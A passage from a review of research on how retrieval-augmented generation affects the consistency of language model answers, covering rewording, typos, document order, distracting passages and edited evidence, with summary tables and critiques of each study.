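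Of the questions the model answered correctly in the original wording, it answered 78% correctly under all six wordings with the passage and 40% without it. The passage made much less difference to the share of all questions that switched between right and wrong, which was 24% with it and 28% without it. One reason is that, without the passage, the model was often wrong under every wording, and those questions don't count as switching even if the wrong answers differed.

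Another of Cho and Watson's measures gave the opposite result. Their "normalised certainty", which is high when a question's answers are concentrated on a few options, was 81.2 with the passage and 90.4 without it. On the training questions, though, it was higher with the passage, at 85.8 compared with 74.7. The measure depends on the number of possible answers to each question, which isn't fixed for free-text questions, so the opposite result probably deserves little weight.

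The larger problem is that the researchers sampled answers at temperature 1 and did not repeat any wording to measure how much answers vary by chance. Sampled answers vary more when the model is unsure, as it presumably was without the passage, so part of the passage's advantage may come from reducing this random variation rather than sensitivity to rewording.

### Repeating the question

An older experiment, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, December 2024), tested whether a milder change, stating the question three or five times in the prompt, affected accuracy. Five models were given 500 questions from each of three datasets, both without a document and with each question's own document.

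Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either condition. The largest shift was closed-book, where Llama-3.1's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 0.24 to 0.30 with five repetitions. The largest open-book shift between one and five repetitions was three points. The average absolute change in accuracy across all models and datasets was about 1.5 points closed-book and 1.3 points open-book. There was little sensitivity for the documents to reduce, so the experiment is a weak test of the 2023 argument.

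Later work repeated the whole prompt, including any supplied text. A model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so repeating the prompt lets it process the second copy with the entire first copy as context. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when models answered without reasoning, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. In one comparison in *PARTREP* (2026), repetition raised Llama 3.2's accuracy from 54.1% to 54.8% but lowered Gemma 4's from 74.0% to 72.9%.

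### Leading questions about health

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) compared answers to medical questions given without documents and with the same documents for every wording. They asked each question in a neutral form, a form that assumed the correct answer, and a form that assumed the wrong one. Dupixent does treat eczema, for example, so the misleading form was "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?"

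Six models answered 27 general health questions, first without a document and then with one helpful document at a time, using 229 documents in total. Another model judged whether each answer took the correct position. The accuracies below are listed in the order of correct, neutral and misleading forms.

| Model | Accuracy without a document (%) | Accuracy with a helpful document (%) | Verdicts that changed without a document (%) | Verdicts that changed with one (%) |
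|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5, 88.9, 66.7 | 97.4, 98.2, 93.0 | At least 25.8 | At most 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.2, 81.6, 66.7 | 96.9, 98.7, 98.7 | At least 18.5 | At most 5.7 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 70.4, 70.4, 63.0 | 96.5, 97.4, 97.4 | At least 7.4 | At most 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.6, 63.0, 51.8 | 98.2, 92.6, 84.3 | At least 29.8 | At most 24.9 |
| Phi-4 | 74.1, 66.7, 55.5 | 96.9, 96.5, 91.7 | At least 18.6 | At most 14.9 |
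| Llama-3 8B | 81.6, 81.6, 59.2 | 95.2, 93.9, 89.1 | At least 22.4 | At most 21.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies. Without a document, GPT-4.1's accuracy differed by 25.8 points between the correct and misleading forms, so at least 25.8% of its verdicts changed. With the helpful document, its error rates on the three forms were 2.6%, 1.8% and 7.0%. A verdict can change between forms only if at least one of the three answers is wrong, so at most 11.4% changed. The helpful document therefore reduced the number of changed verdicts for five of the six models, regardless of which answers were wrong. The margin for Llama is tiny, and with only 27 questions all these figures are imprecise.

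The same comparison on 22 questions about COVID-19 gave more mixed results. The gap between the best and worst forms narrowed for five models but grew from zero to 6.2 points for Claude-3.5-Haiku. Improvements were hard to detect because the models already did well on these questions without documents, and each closed-book answer counted for 4.5 points.

The steadying effect also depended on the document's content. With documents that contradicted the medical consensus, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the general health questions fell to 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6% across the three question forms, a gap of 18 points between the highest and lowest. These questions also pressured the model to agree with the user, so the results may not apply to neutral rewording.

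### Questions that require weighing several trials

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a harder task than finding an answer stated in a document. The models had to draw a conclusion from an average of about five clinical trial abstracts, which stayed the same whether the question was positive ("Does X work for Y?") or negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). A judge model classified the direction of the evidence in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

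Answers to the positive and negative questions agreed 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, with the same abstracts and the models' default sampling settings, the two answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement arose without any change of wording. Framing had a larger effect in conversations where the user kept pressing one view. In those conversations, answers agreed 70.7% of the time between opposite framings and 78.4% between repeats.

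Yun and colleagues also replaced technical terms with plain ones, such as "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "womb cancer", and found no significant difference in agreement. They suggest that the identical abstracts may have reduced the models' sensitivity to style. This would fit the explanation for typos, since the abstracts contain the technical terms that the plain question lacks. But there are no closed-book answers to the same questions for comparison, so it is equally possible that the change of style would have made no difference without the abstracts either.

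## Experiments in which each wording retrieves its own documents

When each wording triggers its own search, as in a working product, the documents can change along with the question. Four studies tested systems this way, and their results seem to conflict. In one, answers agreed more often across wordings with retrieval than without it. In another, systems with retrieval lost about twice as large a share of their accuracy when questions were reworded as the same models did when answering from memory. Both results are probably right, because the researchers measured different things and reworded the questions differently.

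### Atlas and fill-in-the-blank facts

*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, from 2023, is the oldest of the four and the most favourable to retrieval. It mainly studies Atlas, a retrieval-augmented model built from T5. The researchers took the fill-in-the-blank sentences of Elazar and colleagues and removed duplicates, leaving 21,830 facts of 30 types. Each fact came in several wordings, such as "Anne Redpath passed away in ..." and "Anne Redpath's life ended in ...", and the model chose its answer from a fixed list for that type of fact. For each wording, Atlas retrieved 20 passages from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

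| Model | Consistency | Accuracy in the original wording | Correct under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-base, with retrieval | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Atlas-base, without retrieval | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-large, with retrieval | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| T5-base | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| BERT-large | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

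Retrieval raised Atlas-base's consistency from 0.60 to 0.74, slightly above that of LLaMA-65B, which has almost 200 times as many parameters.

Atlas was at a handicap in the closed-book test because its developers trained it to answer with passages and, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody had adapted it to work without them. A version trained on the same data without retrieval would have been a better comparison, but Atlas's developers had not released one. Still, T5-base and BERT-large, which are designed to work without passages, scored 0.59 and 0.60, so this handicap probably explains little of the gap.

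The last column is less favorable to retrieval. Of the facts that Atlas-base got right in the original wording, it got just over half right under every wording with retrieval (0.42 out of 0.80) and about 59% without it (0.24 out of 0.41). So retrieval made pairs of answers agree more often, but a correct answer was slightly less likely to stay correct under every rewording. One likely reason is that retrieval let Atlas answer many questions it could not answer from memory, and those answers depended on finding the right passages each time.

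### Two routes from the wording to the answer

The researchers drew a causal diagram of how wording can affect a retrieval-augmented answer. A question combines a fact F with a template T, the sentence pattern that expresses it. Both can influence the retrieved passages R, and all three can influence the answer O. The template therefore has two routes to the answer, one direct and one through the passages. Ideally, both would be closed:

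R ⊥ T | F

O ⊥ T | R, F

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The first line holds if the retriever returns the same passages for every wording of a fact. The second line holds if the generator, given those passages, gives the same answer to every wording. A system that met both conditions would be perfectly consistent.

Two wordings of the same fact shared an average of 51% of the passages returned by the Atlas retriever, or about ten out of twenty. Questions of the same type about different subjects shared only 1%. But the overlap correlated only weakly (0.16) with whether the answers agreed. Different passages can state the same fact, and the generator can answer without using the passages it receives.

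To separate the two routes, the researchers then overrode the retriever and gave Atlas-base the same passages for every wording of a fact.

| Passages | Consistency | Accuracy | Correct under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate search for each wording | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| The same relevant passages for every wording | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| The same passages, about a different subject | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
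| The same random passages | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

With fixed relevant passages, consistency was 0.19 higher than in the closed-book setting. When passages were retrieved separately for each wording, that gain shrank by 0.05, or about a quarter. Fixed but irrelevant passages left consistency at roughly the closed-book level, so the benefit of retrieval came from what the passages were about.

Even with identical relevant passages, about a fifth of answer pairs disagreed. Part of this disagreement came from the test itself. Some templates produced odd sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and some answer lists included both Glasgow and Scotland, so the scorer could count two compatible answers as a disagreement. Both problems affected every model tested. Atlas was also more consistent when it chose an answer that the passages mentioned often, which suggests that some of its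 inconsistency came from relying less on the text.

### Informal, misspelt and translated questions

*Out of Style* used questions closer to what people type into a search box, taken from PopQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO (searches on Bing) and EntityQuestions (simple questions about named people and things). The researchers used 5,000 original questions from each dataset for each kind of change. GPT-4o-mini made the questions less formal, less readable or more polite. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Programs added typos, or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered using five passages retrieved by either Contriever or ModernBERT.

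On PopQA, rewording caused an average relative drop in accuracy of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. The detailed results for the nine models give an average drop of about 19.5% with retrieval, which is a little below the reported 22.53% but still far above the drop without retrieval.

The systems with retrieval very probably remained more accurate than the closed-book models after rewording, even though their relative drop was larger (22.53% against 10.78%). With those drops, they would stay ahead if their original accuracy was at least 15% higher than the closed-book accuracy. They averaged about 0.53 on the original questions, so the closed-book models would have needed about 0.46 to catch up. The closed-book models very probably scored lower than that, because PopQA asks about obscure subjects that models often know nothing about. If so, the absolute drop was also larger with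 retrieval.

The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the retriever, partly because making the questions informal hardly affected the closed-book answers. Their figures for recall, the share of questions for which the answer appeared somewhere in the five passages, support this. The next table compares the relative drop in recall, calculated from the reported figures, with the average relative drop in accuracy, both with ModernBERT.

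| Change to the question | PopQA recall (%) | PopQA accuracy (%) | Natural Questions recall (%) | Natural Questions accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | 10.7 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Less formal | 13.7 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Less readable | 17.7 | 18.2 | 10.1 | 15.2 |
| Typos | 22.5 | 20.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Translated and back | 29.7 | 33.9 | 18.2 | 26.6 |

On PopQA, recall and accuracy fell by similar amounts. Typos reduced accuracy slightly less than recall on both datasets, which suggests that a model can handle a typo if it receives the right passage. Translation reduced accuracy more than recall, so it probably impaired generation as well as retrieval.

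Translation may also have changed some of the questions. In one example, "HMS Blankney" became "HMS Blankey". Two annotators judged that about 95% of 250 rewordings kept their meaning, but their rules allowed up to two wrong characters in a name. A retriever may return passages about something else after such an error, even though a person would usually guess the intended ship. Users do misspell names, so it is reasonable to count this as a failure of the system, but it is a harsher test than a careful paraphrase.

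The main results count an answer as correct if it contains the expected string, which affects the results on MS MARCO. When GPT-5-mini judged the answers of Qwen2.5-72B instead, the drop for informal questions on that dataset shrank from 20.7% to 4.1%, so most of the apparent damage seems to have been a change in how the answers were phrased. On PopQA, the two scoring methods gave similar drops (10.7% and 11.8% for informal questions, 33.7% and 35.6% for translated ones), so the comparison with closed-book answering does not seem to have this problem. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, but chance gains and losses should largely cancel out over thousands of questions.

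### Repairing the search

If the retriever causes most of the damage, a better search should reduce it. The researchers tried two common additions to RAG systems. The first, HyDE, is a form of query expansion: a language model writes an imaginary document that answers the question, and the retriever looks for passages similar to that document. These are the relative drops in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, in percent:

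| Change to the question | Contriever | Contriever with HyDE | ModernBERT | ModernBERT with HyDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | 6.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Less formal | 16.7 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| Less readable | 19.3 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 13.1 |
| Typos | 26.5 | 9.6 | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Translated and back | 34.2 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 40.9 |

HyDE reduced every drop except the one for translated questions, and it cut the drop for typos by more than half. A model that writes an imaginary document tends to correct the spelling and leave out the small talk, so the retriever receives much the same text for each wording. But if translation has garbled a name, the model may write a document about the wrong thing.

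The researchers consider HyDE's benefits insufficient with ModernBERT, where it also lowered recall on the original questions by about 5%. That judgment seems a little harsh given the results for typos, but a system whose users mostly type clean questions might well do better without HyDE.

The second addition was a reranker, a slower model that re-scores the passages the retriever found and moves the best ones to the top. This can help because rewording often pushes the right passage down the list without removing it. With Contriever, typos lowered recall by 22.2% among the first five passages but by 12.0% among the first hundred. On average, reranking improved answers to reworded questions by 8.5% and answers to the original questions by 1.8%.

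The Contriever results are less encouraging. For mistyped PopQA questions, reranking raised recall from 0.43 to 0.54 but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 0.346 to 0.349. A gain in recall that large would normally produce more correct answers, and it is unclear from the results why it did not here.

### Stable errors that become unstable

Ganesh and colleagues looked at individual questions instead of overall accuracy. They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice benchmarks of factual knowledge, at first without retrieval, and varied the prompts, for example by shuffling the answer options. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat scored 34.8% and Llama3-8B-Instruct 34.6%, each with a standard deviation of at most about half a point across 20 orderings. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct did so on 31.0%.

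They then called a question stable if two randomly chosen prompts gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. With ten wordings, at least nine must give the same answer. This sorts the questions into three groups: stable and correct, stable but wrong, and unstable. Unstable questions stay in the third group whether or not the standard prompt gives the right answer.

The researchers used the groups to examine four scores meant to detect false answers, including perplexity and entropy. They computed each score from the standard prompt alone and compared its averages across the 16 models. Across three benchmarks, the scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in eleven of twelve comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such scores detect consistency and not correctness. That conclusion is too strong, because the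 scores differed between right and wrong answers in half the comparisons. A significant difference between averages also doesn't show how well a score would sort individual questions. But the result does support the link between confidence and steadiness on which the 2023 argument depends, with confidence measured here from a single prompt.

The researchers used BM25 to search Wikipedia in the tests with retrieval. The two benchmarks were Wiki-FACTOR, in which the model picks the true continuation of a passage, and FEVER, in which it judges whether a claim is true. Another model paraphrased each prompt ten times, and the researchers did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

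Retrieval made the answers to many questions stable and correct. Among the remaining questions, more went from stable wrong answers to unstable answers than the reverse. Paraphrases of the unstable questions were much more likely to retrieve different documents.

Retrieval can improve a model's answers while making them less consistent. Suppose a model without retrieval answers "Cairo" to all ten wordings of the question about where the Blue Nile and the White Nile meet. With retrieval, six of the wordings find a page that names Khartoum, and the model answers those correctly but still answers "Cairo" to the other four. Accuracy on this question rises from 0% to 60%, while consistency falls from 100% to 47%.

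Ganesh and colleagues attribute the new instability to the retriever, which is plausible, especially with BM25, because it treats a synonym as a different word. But they did not rerun the paraphrases with fixed documents, so they cannot rule out that difficult questions tend to produce both varied search results and unstable answers.

### Comparing separate searches with a shared one

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* tested each paraphrase once with the documents that paraphrase retrieved and once with the documents retrieved for the original question. The system returned five passages of up to 512 tokens, and the generator used greedy decoding. A larger model judged whether each pair of answers gave the same information.

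They measured the overlap between two sets of documents by the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If two wordings each retrieve five documents and share three, seven different documents are involved, so the index is 3/7, or 43%. An index of 27% therefore corresponds to about two shared documents out of five, and 52% to a little over three. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

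| Dataset | Document overlap (Jaccard, %) | Judged consistency, separate searches (%) | Judged consistency, same documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue all require the model to combine several facts. ELI5 questions need long explanations, and the researchers used Natural Questions for long answers too.

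Giving every wording the same documents raised consistency on every dataset, by between 9 and 22 points. This removed nearly half of the disagreement on TriviaQA and between a quarter and about two fifths on the other datasets, so more than half of the disagreement remained on every dataset. Improving the retriever alone would therefore leave much of the prompt sensitivity in place.

Comparing whole datasets can hide the effect of retrieval. TriviaQA has the second-lowest document overlap but by far the highest consistency, probably because its questions are easier and many pages contain the answer. A comparison of questions within Natural Questions is more informative:

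| Document overlap (Jaccard) | Share of questions (%) | Judged consistency, separate searches (%) | Judged consistency, same documents (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31 | 41.5 | 67.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 4.3 |

When the documents were the same, answers to questions with low overlap were hardly less consistent than answers to the other questions. They should have been less consistent if low overlap were merely a sign of difficult questions. This is the best evidence in the four studies that changing the documents itself makes answers change. It also answers the main doubt about Ganesh and colleagues' explanation, although for a different retriever and dataset.

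Without closed-book runs, these figures still cannot show whether retrieval itself helped. Most of the accuracies are also whole percentages, which suggests only about a hundred questions per dataset, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Training the generator for consistency

The same researchers trained the generator to give similar answers to different wordings, even when each wording retrieved its own documents. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Their version, PS-GRPO, rewards an answer for resembling the answers to *other* paraphrases of the same question. With n paraphrases and g sampled answers to each, the reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to all those answers:

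r_ij = (1 / ((n−1)g)) × Σ_(u≠i) Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

Here o_ij is the answer that receives the reward, and o_um is answer m to another paraphrase u. The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases. The program then subtracts the average reward for that paraphrase and divides by the standard deviation, so an answer counts as good if it agrees with answers to the other paraphrases more than the average answer to its own paraphrase does.

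The researchers used six paraphrases of each question and four answers to each paraphrase. The full formula would require comparing each of the 24 answers with the 20 answers to the other paraphrases, or 480 comparisons per question. To save time, they compared each answer with three others, one from each of three randomly chosen paraphrases, which reduced the total to 72.

Rewarding agreement alone could teach a model to repeat the same wrong or empty answer. For the four datasets with short answers, the researchers therefore added a reward for matching the correct answer. For ELI5 and Natural Questions they used no correct answers, but penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They call the trained system Con-RAG. Its results with Llama-3.1-8B:

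| Dataset | Judged consistency after training, separate searches (%) | Judged consistency after training, same documents (%) | Accuracy before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 91.3 | 93.0 | 74, 83 |
| HotpotQA | 73.6 | 88.2 | 42, 48 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 77.8 | 95.5 | 37, 40 |
| MuSiQue | 72.3 | 92.7 | 12, 25 |
| ELI5 | 72.7 | 80.8 | 74, 78 |
| Natural Questions | 59.3 | 75.5 | 61, 59 |

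For the first four datasets, accuracy is the share of answers that contain the expected string. For the last two, it is based on a judge's verdict.

On the four short-answer datasets, the trained model answered more consistently with separate searches than the untrained model did with identical documents. Differences in the retrieved documents still reduced the trained model's consistency, though. For the Natural Questions items with the lowest document overlap, training raised consistency with separate searches from 41.5% to 55.2%, and giving the trained model the same documents for every wording added another 19.6 points.

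The accuracy gains probably come more from the correct answers used in training than from the reward for consistency. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA with a reward for consistency alone, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 42.0% to 51.5%, but the share that contained the right answer rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%. The model had mostly learned to give shorter answers. Judged consistency still improved, from 73.0% to 79.0%.

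To test whether a reward based on shared words produces little more than shared wording, the researchers replaced BLEU with a measure of similarity in meaning. On Natural Questions, the answers then had less wording in common, but judged consistency was about the same (60.1% against 59.3%). The improvement also carried over to a new dataset, ELI5, where the model trained on Natural Questions reached 69.5%, compared with 62.8% for the untrained model.

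Another training method shows that word overlap can be a misleading measure of consistency. When the researchers trained the model to copy reference answers on Natural Questions, the word overlap between its answers to different paraphrases rose from 14.2 to 37.1, but judged consistency fell to 36.2% and judged accuracy fell from 61% to 22%.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

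| Study | Retriever | Rewording | Main measure | Accuracy on the original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* | Atlas's own, 20 passages | Sentence templates with the name unchanged | Agreement between pairs of answers | 41% without retrieval, 80% with it |
| *Out of Style* | Contriever or ModernBERT, 5 passages | Tone, readability, typos, translation | Relative drop in accuracy | About 53% with retrieval on PopQA |
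| Ganesh and colleagues | BM25 | Automatic paraphrases, unchecked | Stable and unstable answers | 35% to 50% without retrieval on Wiki-FACTOR, for the largest model of each family |
| *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* | E5, 5 passages | Paraphrases by a larger model | Judged agreement between pairs of answers | 12% to 74% with retrieval |

The choice of measure alone could produce the apparent conflict between the Atlas results and those on PopQA. Here is an invented case with 100 questions, each asked in two wordings:

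| | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording | 30 | 60 |
| Still correct after rewording | 27 | 47 |
| Wrong both times, with the same answer | 28 | 20 |
| Wrong both times, with different answers | 42 | 20 |
| Relative drop in accuracy | 10% | 22% |
| Consistency | 55% | 67% |

Retrieval doubles the relative drop in accuracy but still raises consistency by 12 points, because it replaces wrong guesses, which vary a great deal between wordings, with correct answers, most of which stay correct. The drop in accuracy does not reflect that benefit, because answers that are wrong under both wordings do not affect it. Atlas's results are roughly similar. Retrieval doubled its accuracy and raised its consistency, although a correct answer became slightly less likely to stay correct under every rewording. The studies most and least favourable to retrieval seem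 to agree on that last point.

Retrieval adds correct answers mostly on questions the model cannot answer from memory, and it loses those answers when a search misses the right page. A closed-book model already gets those questions wrong, so its small relative drop on PopQA partly reflects its low starting accuracy.

The kind of rewording probably explains much of the rest. The Atlas templates changed only the words around a name, and the name is usually the most important part of a query for retrieval. Polite rewordings also tend to preserve names, and they did the least damage in *Out of Style*. Typos and translation can corrupt a name, and they reduced recall on PopQA the most.

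Paraphrasing can also change a question's meaning. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* used a model to write its short-answer paraphrases, showing it the correct answer and telling it to keep that answer valid. On HotpotQA, the share of exact matches was 37.0% for the original questions and 36.4% for these paraphrases, a relative drop of 2%. When the paraphrasing model did not see the answer, the share fell to 27.4%, a relative drop of 26%. In one case it turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. Seeing the answer may also have led the model to write easier questions, so the true effect of paraphrasing that preserves meaning could be somewhat above 2%.

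Such drift probably explains only a small part of the drop reported in *Out of Style*, because the annotators rejected only about 5% of the rewordings they checked. It is a more serious concern for the tests by Ganesh and colleagues, who had no such check. A paraphrase that changes the question should retrieve different documents, and their measure would count the resulting change in the answer as instability.

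The retriever may matter less than the number of passages it returns. Atlas's retriever has the same basic design as Contriever, whose recall fell by 22% with typos. But Atlas read 20 passages for each question, so if it lost half of them, the other ten might still contain the answer. A system that reads five passages would have fewer left. This explanation is a guess, because none of the studies varied the number of passages while comparing answers with and without retrieval. However, recall fell less in longer lists of passages, which supports it.

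The 2023 argument may still hold for the generator. Atlas was more consistent with fixed relevant passages than without retrieval, and it lost only part of that gain when each wording retrieved its own passages. The consistency of the whole system depends on whether the search still finds a useful passage after the wording changes, as Perçin and colleagues also found when they replaced the right documents with a real retriever.

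## How the order, relevance and kind of supplied text change answers

Supplied documents usually make up most of the prompt. With five documents of 100 words each, the eight-word question about the Cannes film festival would be less than 2% of the text. The documents can change even when the question doesn't, a source of variation that a closed-book model doesn't have. Documents might therefore make an answer more stable when a user rewords the question, but less stable when the search returns the same pages in a new order.

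Reordering documents leaves the information in the prompt unchanged, so a robust model should give the same answer. Replacing or editing a document changes the evidence, so a different answer may be reasonable. Irrelevant text should not change the answer either, but in *The Illusion of Robustness* it changed many individual results.

### Shuffling the same documents

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of document order on 1,000 items from Natural Questions. They gave Llama-3-8B five documents per question, including the one with the answer, kept that document in a fixed position and shuffled the rest. Shuffling produced a wrong answer for 50.8% of the questions when the document with the answer came first, and for 85.5% when it came fourth. Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, though the larger ones were somewhat steadier.

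The paper defines these rates loosely, but they are probably the share of questions that the model got wrong under at least one order. If they were the share of orders that led to a wrong answer, the model would have been right only 14.5% of the time with the right document fourth, yet its ordinary accuracy on this dataset with the same retriever was 45.8%. If the first reading is correct, trying more orders can raise the rates but not lower them, as with ambiguity. The rates also seem to include questions that the model gets wrong in every order, which are not evidence of sensitivity.

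The researchers tried all 120 orders of the five documents to find where in the network the runs diverge. At each layer, they recorded the internal state at the end of the prompt and grouped similar states into clusters. The states were fairly close together in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers and moved further apart in the upper layers. The most order-sensitive questions differed from the rest mainly in the upper layers.

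Some separation is unavoidable, because runs whose answers begin with different tokens must differ by the last layer. Much of the divergence comes in the late layers, which is more informative because it suggests that order affects how the model selects an answer more than how it first processes the text. But the clusters do not show what causes the split.

### Order and number of documents across eleven models

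Order appears to matter much less in a broader benchmark. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, whose questions need information from several sources. The models received between 5 and 100 documents in the retriever's order, in reverse order and shuffled. They used greedy decoding, and another model judged their answers.

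They defined three measures, each of which reaches 100% for a perfectly robust model:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the closed-book answer.
- Size robustness is the share of cases in which an answer is at least as good as the answers from every smaller set of documents.
- Order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the three orders.

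Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini exceeded 90%. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers need not worry much about order or the number of documents. But a model can score high on the order measure even if many of its verdicts change. If a verdict switches between right and wrong in one of three orders, σ is 0.47 and the question scores about 0.06. An overall score of 80% would then mean that roughly 21% of cases changed verdict, and a score of 90% that roughly 11% did. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as no change.

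Retrieval also made some answers worse. Mistral-Large did worse with retrieval than without it on about 14% of the questions, enough to lower its overall accuracy. Such losses can occur only on questions that a model answers at least partly correctly without retrieval. If a model answered half the questions correctly without retrieval, losses on 14% of all questions would affect 28% of those it had answered correctly. Larger models often had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones because they had more correct answers that retrieval could make worse.

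For most models, average accuracy rose as the number of documents grew, but some individual answers got worse. Accuracy rose much faster when the researchers picked the best answer to each question from all the document counts tried so far. Picking the best answer from the three document orders also produced a large gain, so no single order suited every question.

GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the documents in the retriever's order, while the other models did better with the reverse. The prompt ended with the question, so reversing the documents put the highest-ranked one next to it. In *Stable-RAG*, the question came first, and the right document helped most when it came first among the documents, again next to the question. A document's closeness to the question may therefore matter more than whether it comes first or last.

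### Distracting and damaged documents

A document about the right subject that lacks the answer can do more harm than a change of order. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), adding one such document to the one containing the answer cut accuracy by up to 25%. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues found that for more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from retrievers that compare meaning included at least one highly distracting passage. They counted a passage as highly distracting if it gave a model more than an 80% chance of attempting an answer when it should have declined.

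In controlled tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a strong distractor lowered accuracy more when it was closer to the question. Accuracy was 80.8% when the right passage came first among five and only weak distractors followed it. It fell to 75.1% with a strong distractor in third place and to 72.9% with one in fifth place, next to the question.

More documents can also hurt a small model. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, raised the number of passages from two to five for flan-t5-base, an early model. The share of questions with the answer in the prompt rose from 70% to 80%, but answer quality peaked at three passages and then fell. The model read at most 512 tokens, and prompts with five passages averaged 470. Some prompts may have lost their final words, including the question, so this result may have little bearing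 on models that can read 100 documents.

In *TempPerturb-Eval*, Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) tested five models on damaged documents at different sampling temperatures. They took 600 HotpotQA questions with the sentences needed to answer them, and damaged one or two of those sentences by replacing the later part of the evidence with irrelevant sentences from the same article, deleting it, or masking its names. Each model answered each version three times at temperatures up to 2.0.

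At temperatures of 0.6 or below, the models performed fairly well despite the damage, but at 1.4 or above the same damage severely harmed most models' performance. Temperature divides the margin in logits, which helps explain the difference. In the earlier invented example, the open-book odds of 17 to 1 at temperature 1 become about 112 to 1 at 0.6 and only 4 to 1 at 2.0. Damage that narrows the margin therefore matters more when a high temperature has already narrowed it. Temperature barely affected DeepSeek's reasoning model, though its service may have ignored the setting.

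Even at 0.6, missing evidence led to refusals, much as random documents did for Gemma. For example, GPT-4o declined to say which American university had the third-largest campus because the document gave no campus sizes. The main score compared the meaning of each answer with that of a reference sentence, so an answer with one wrong name could still score well. The study also had no closed-book runs, so it is unclear whether the damaged documents were worse than none.

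### Edited evidence and instructions about trust

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, took a document that supported the right answer and edited one statement, making the statement support a particular wrong answer of the same type. They tested a "strict" instruction, which told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and a "soft" one, which told it to prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflicted with well-known facts. In one case, a model that answered "Tomb Raider" from memory kept that answer under the soft instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

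They tested fifteen systems on three sets of questions. For each system, they took the questions it had answered correctly closed-book and counted how often it adopted the planted answer. These are the averages for TriviaQA, calculated from the published results:

| Systems | Adopted the planted answer, strict (%) | Adopted the planted answer, soft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial-service models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 9.8 |
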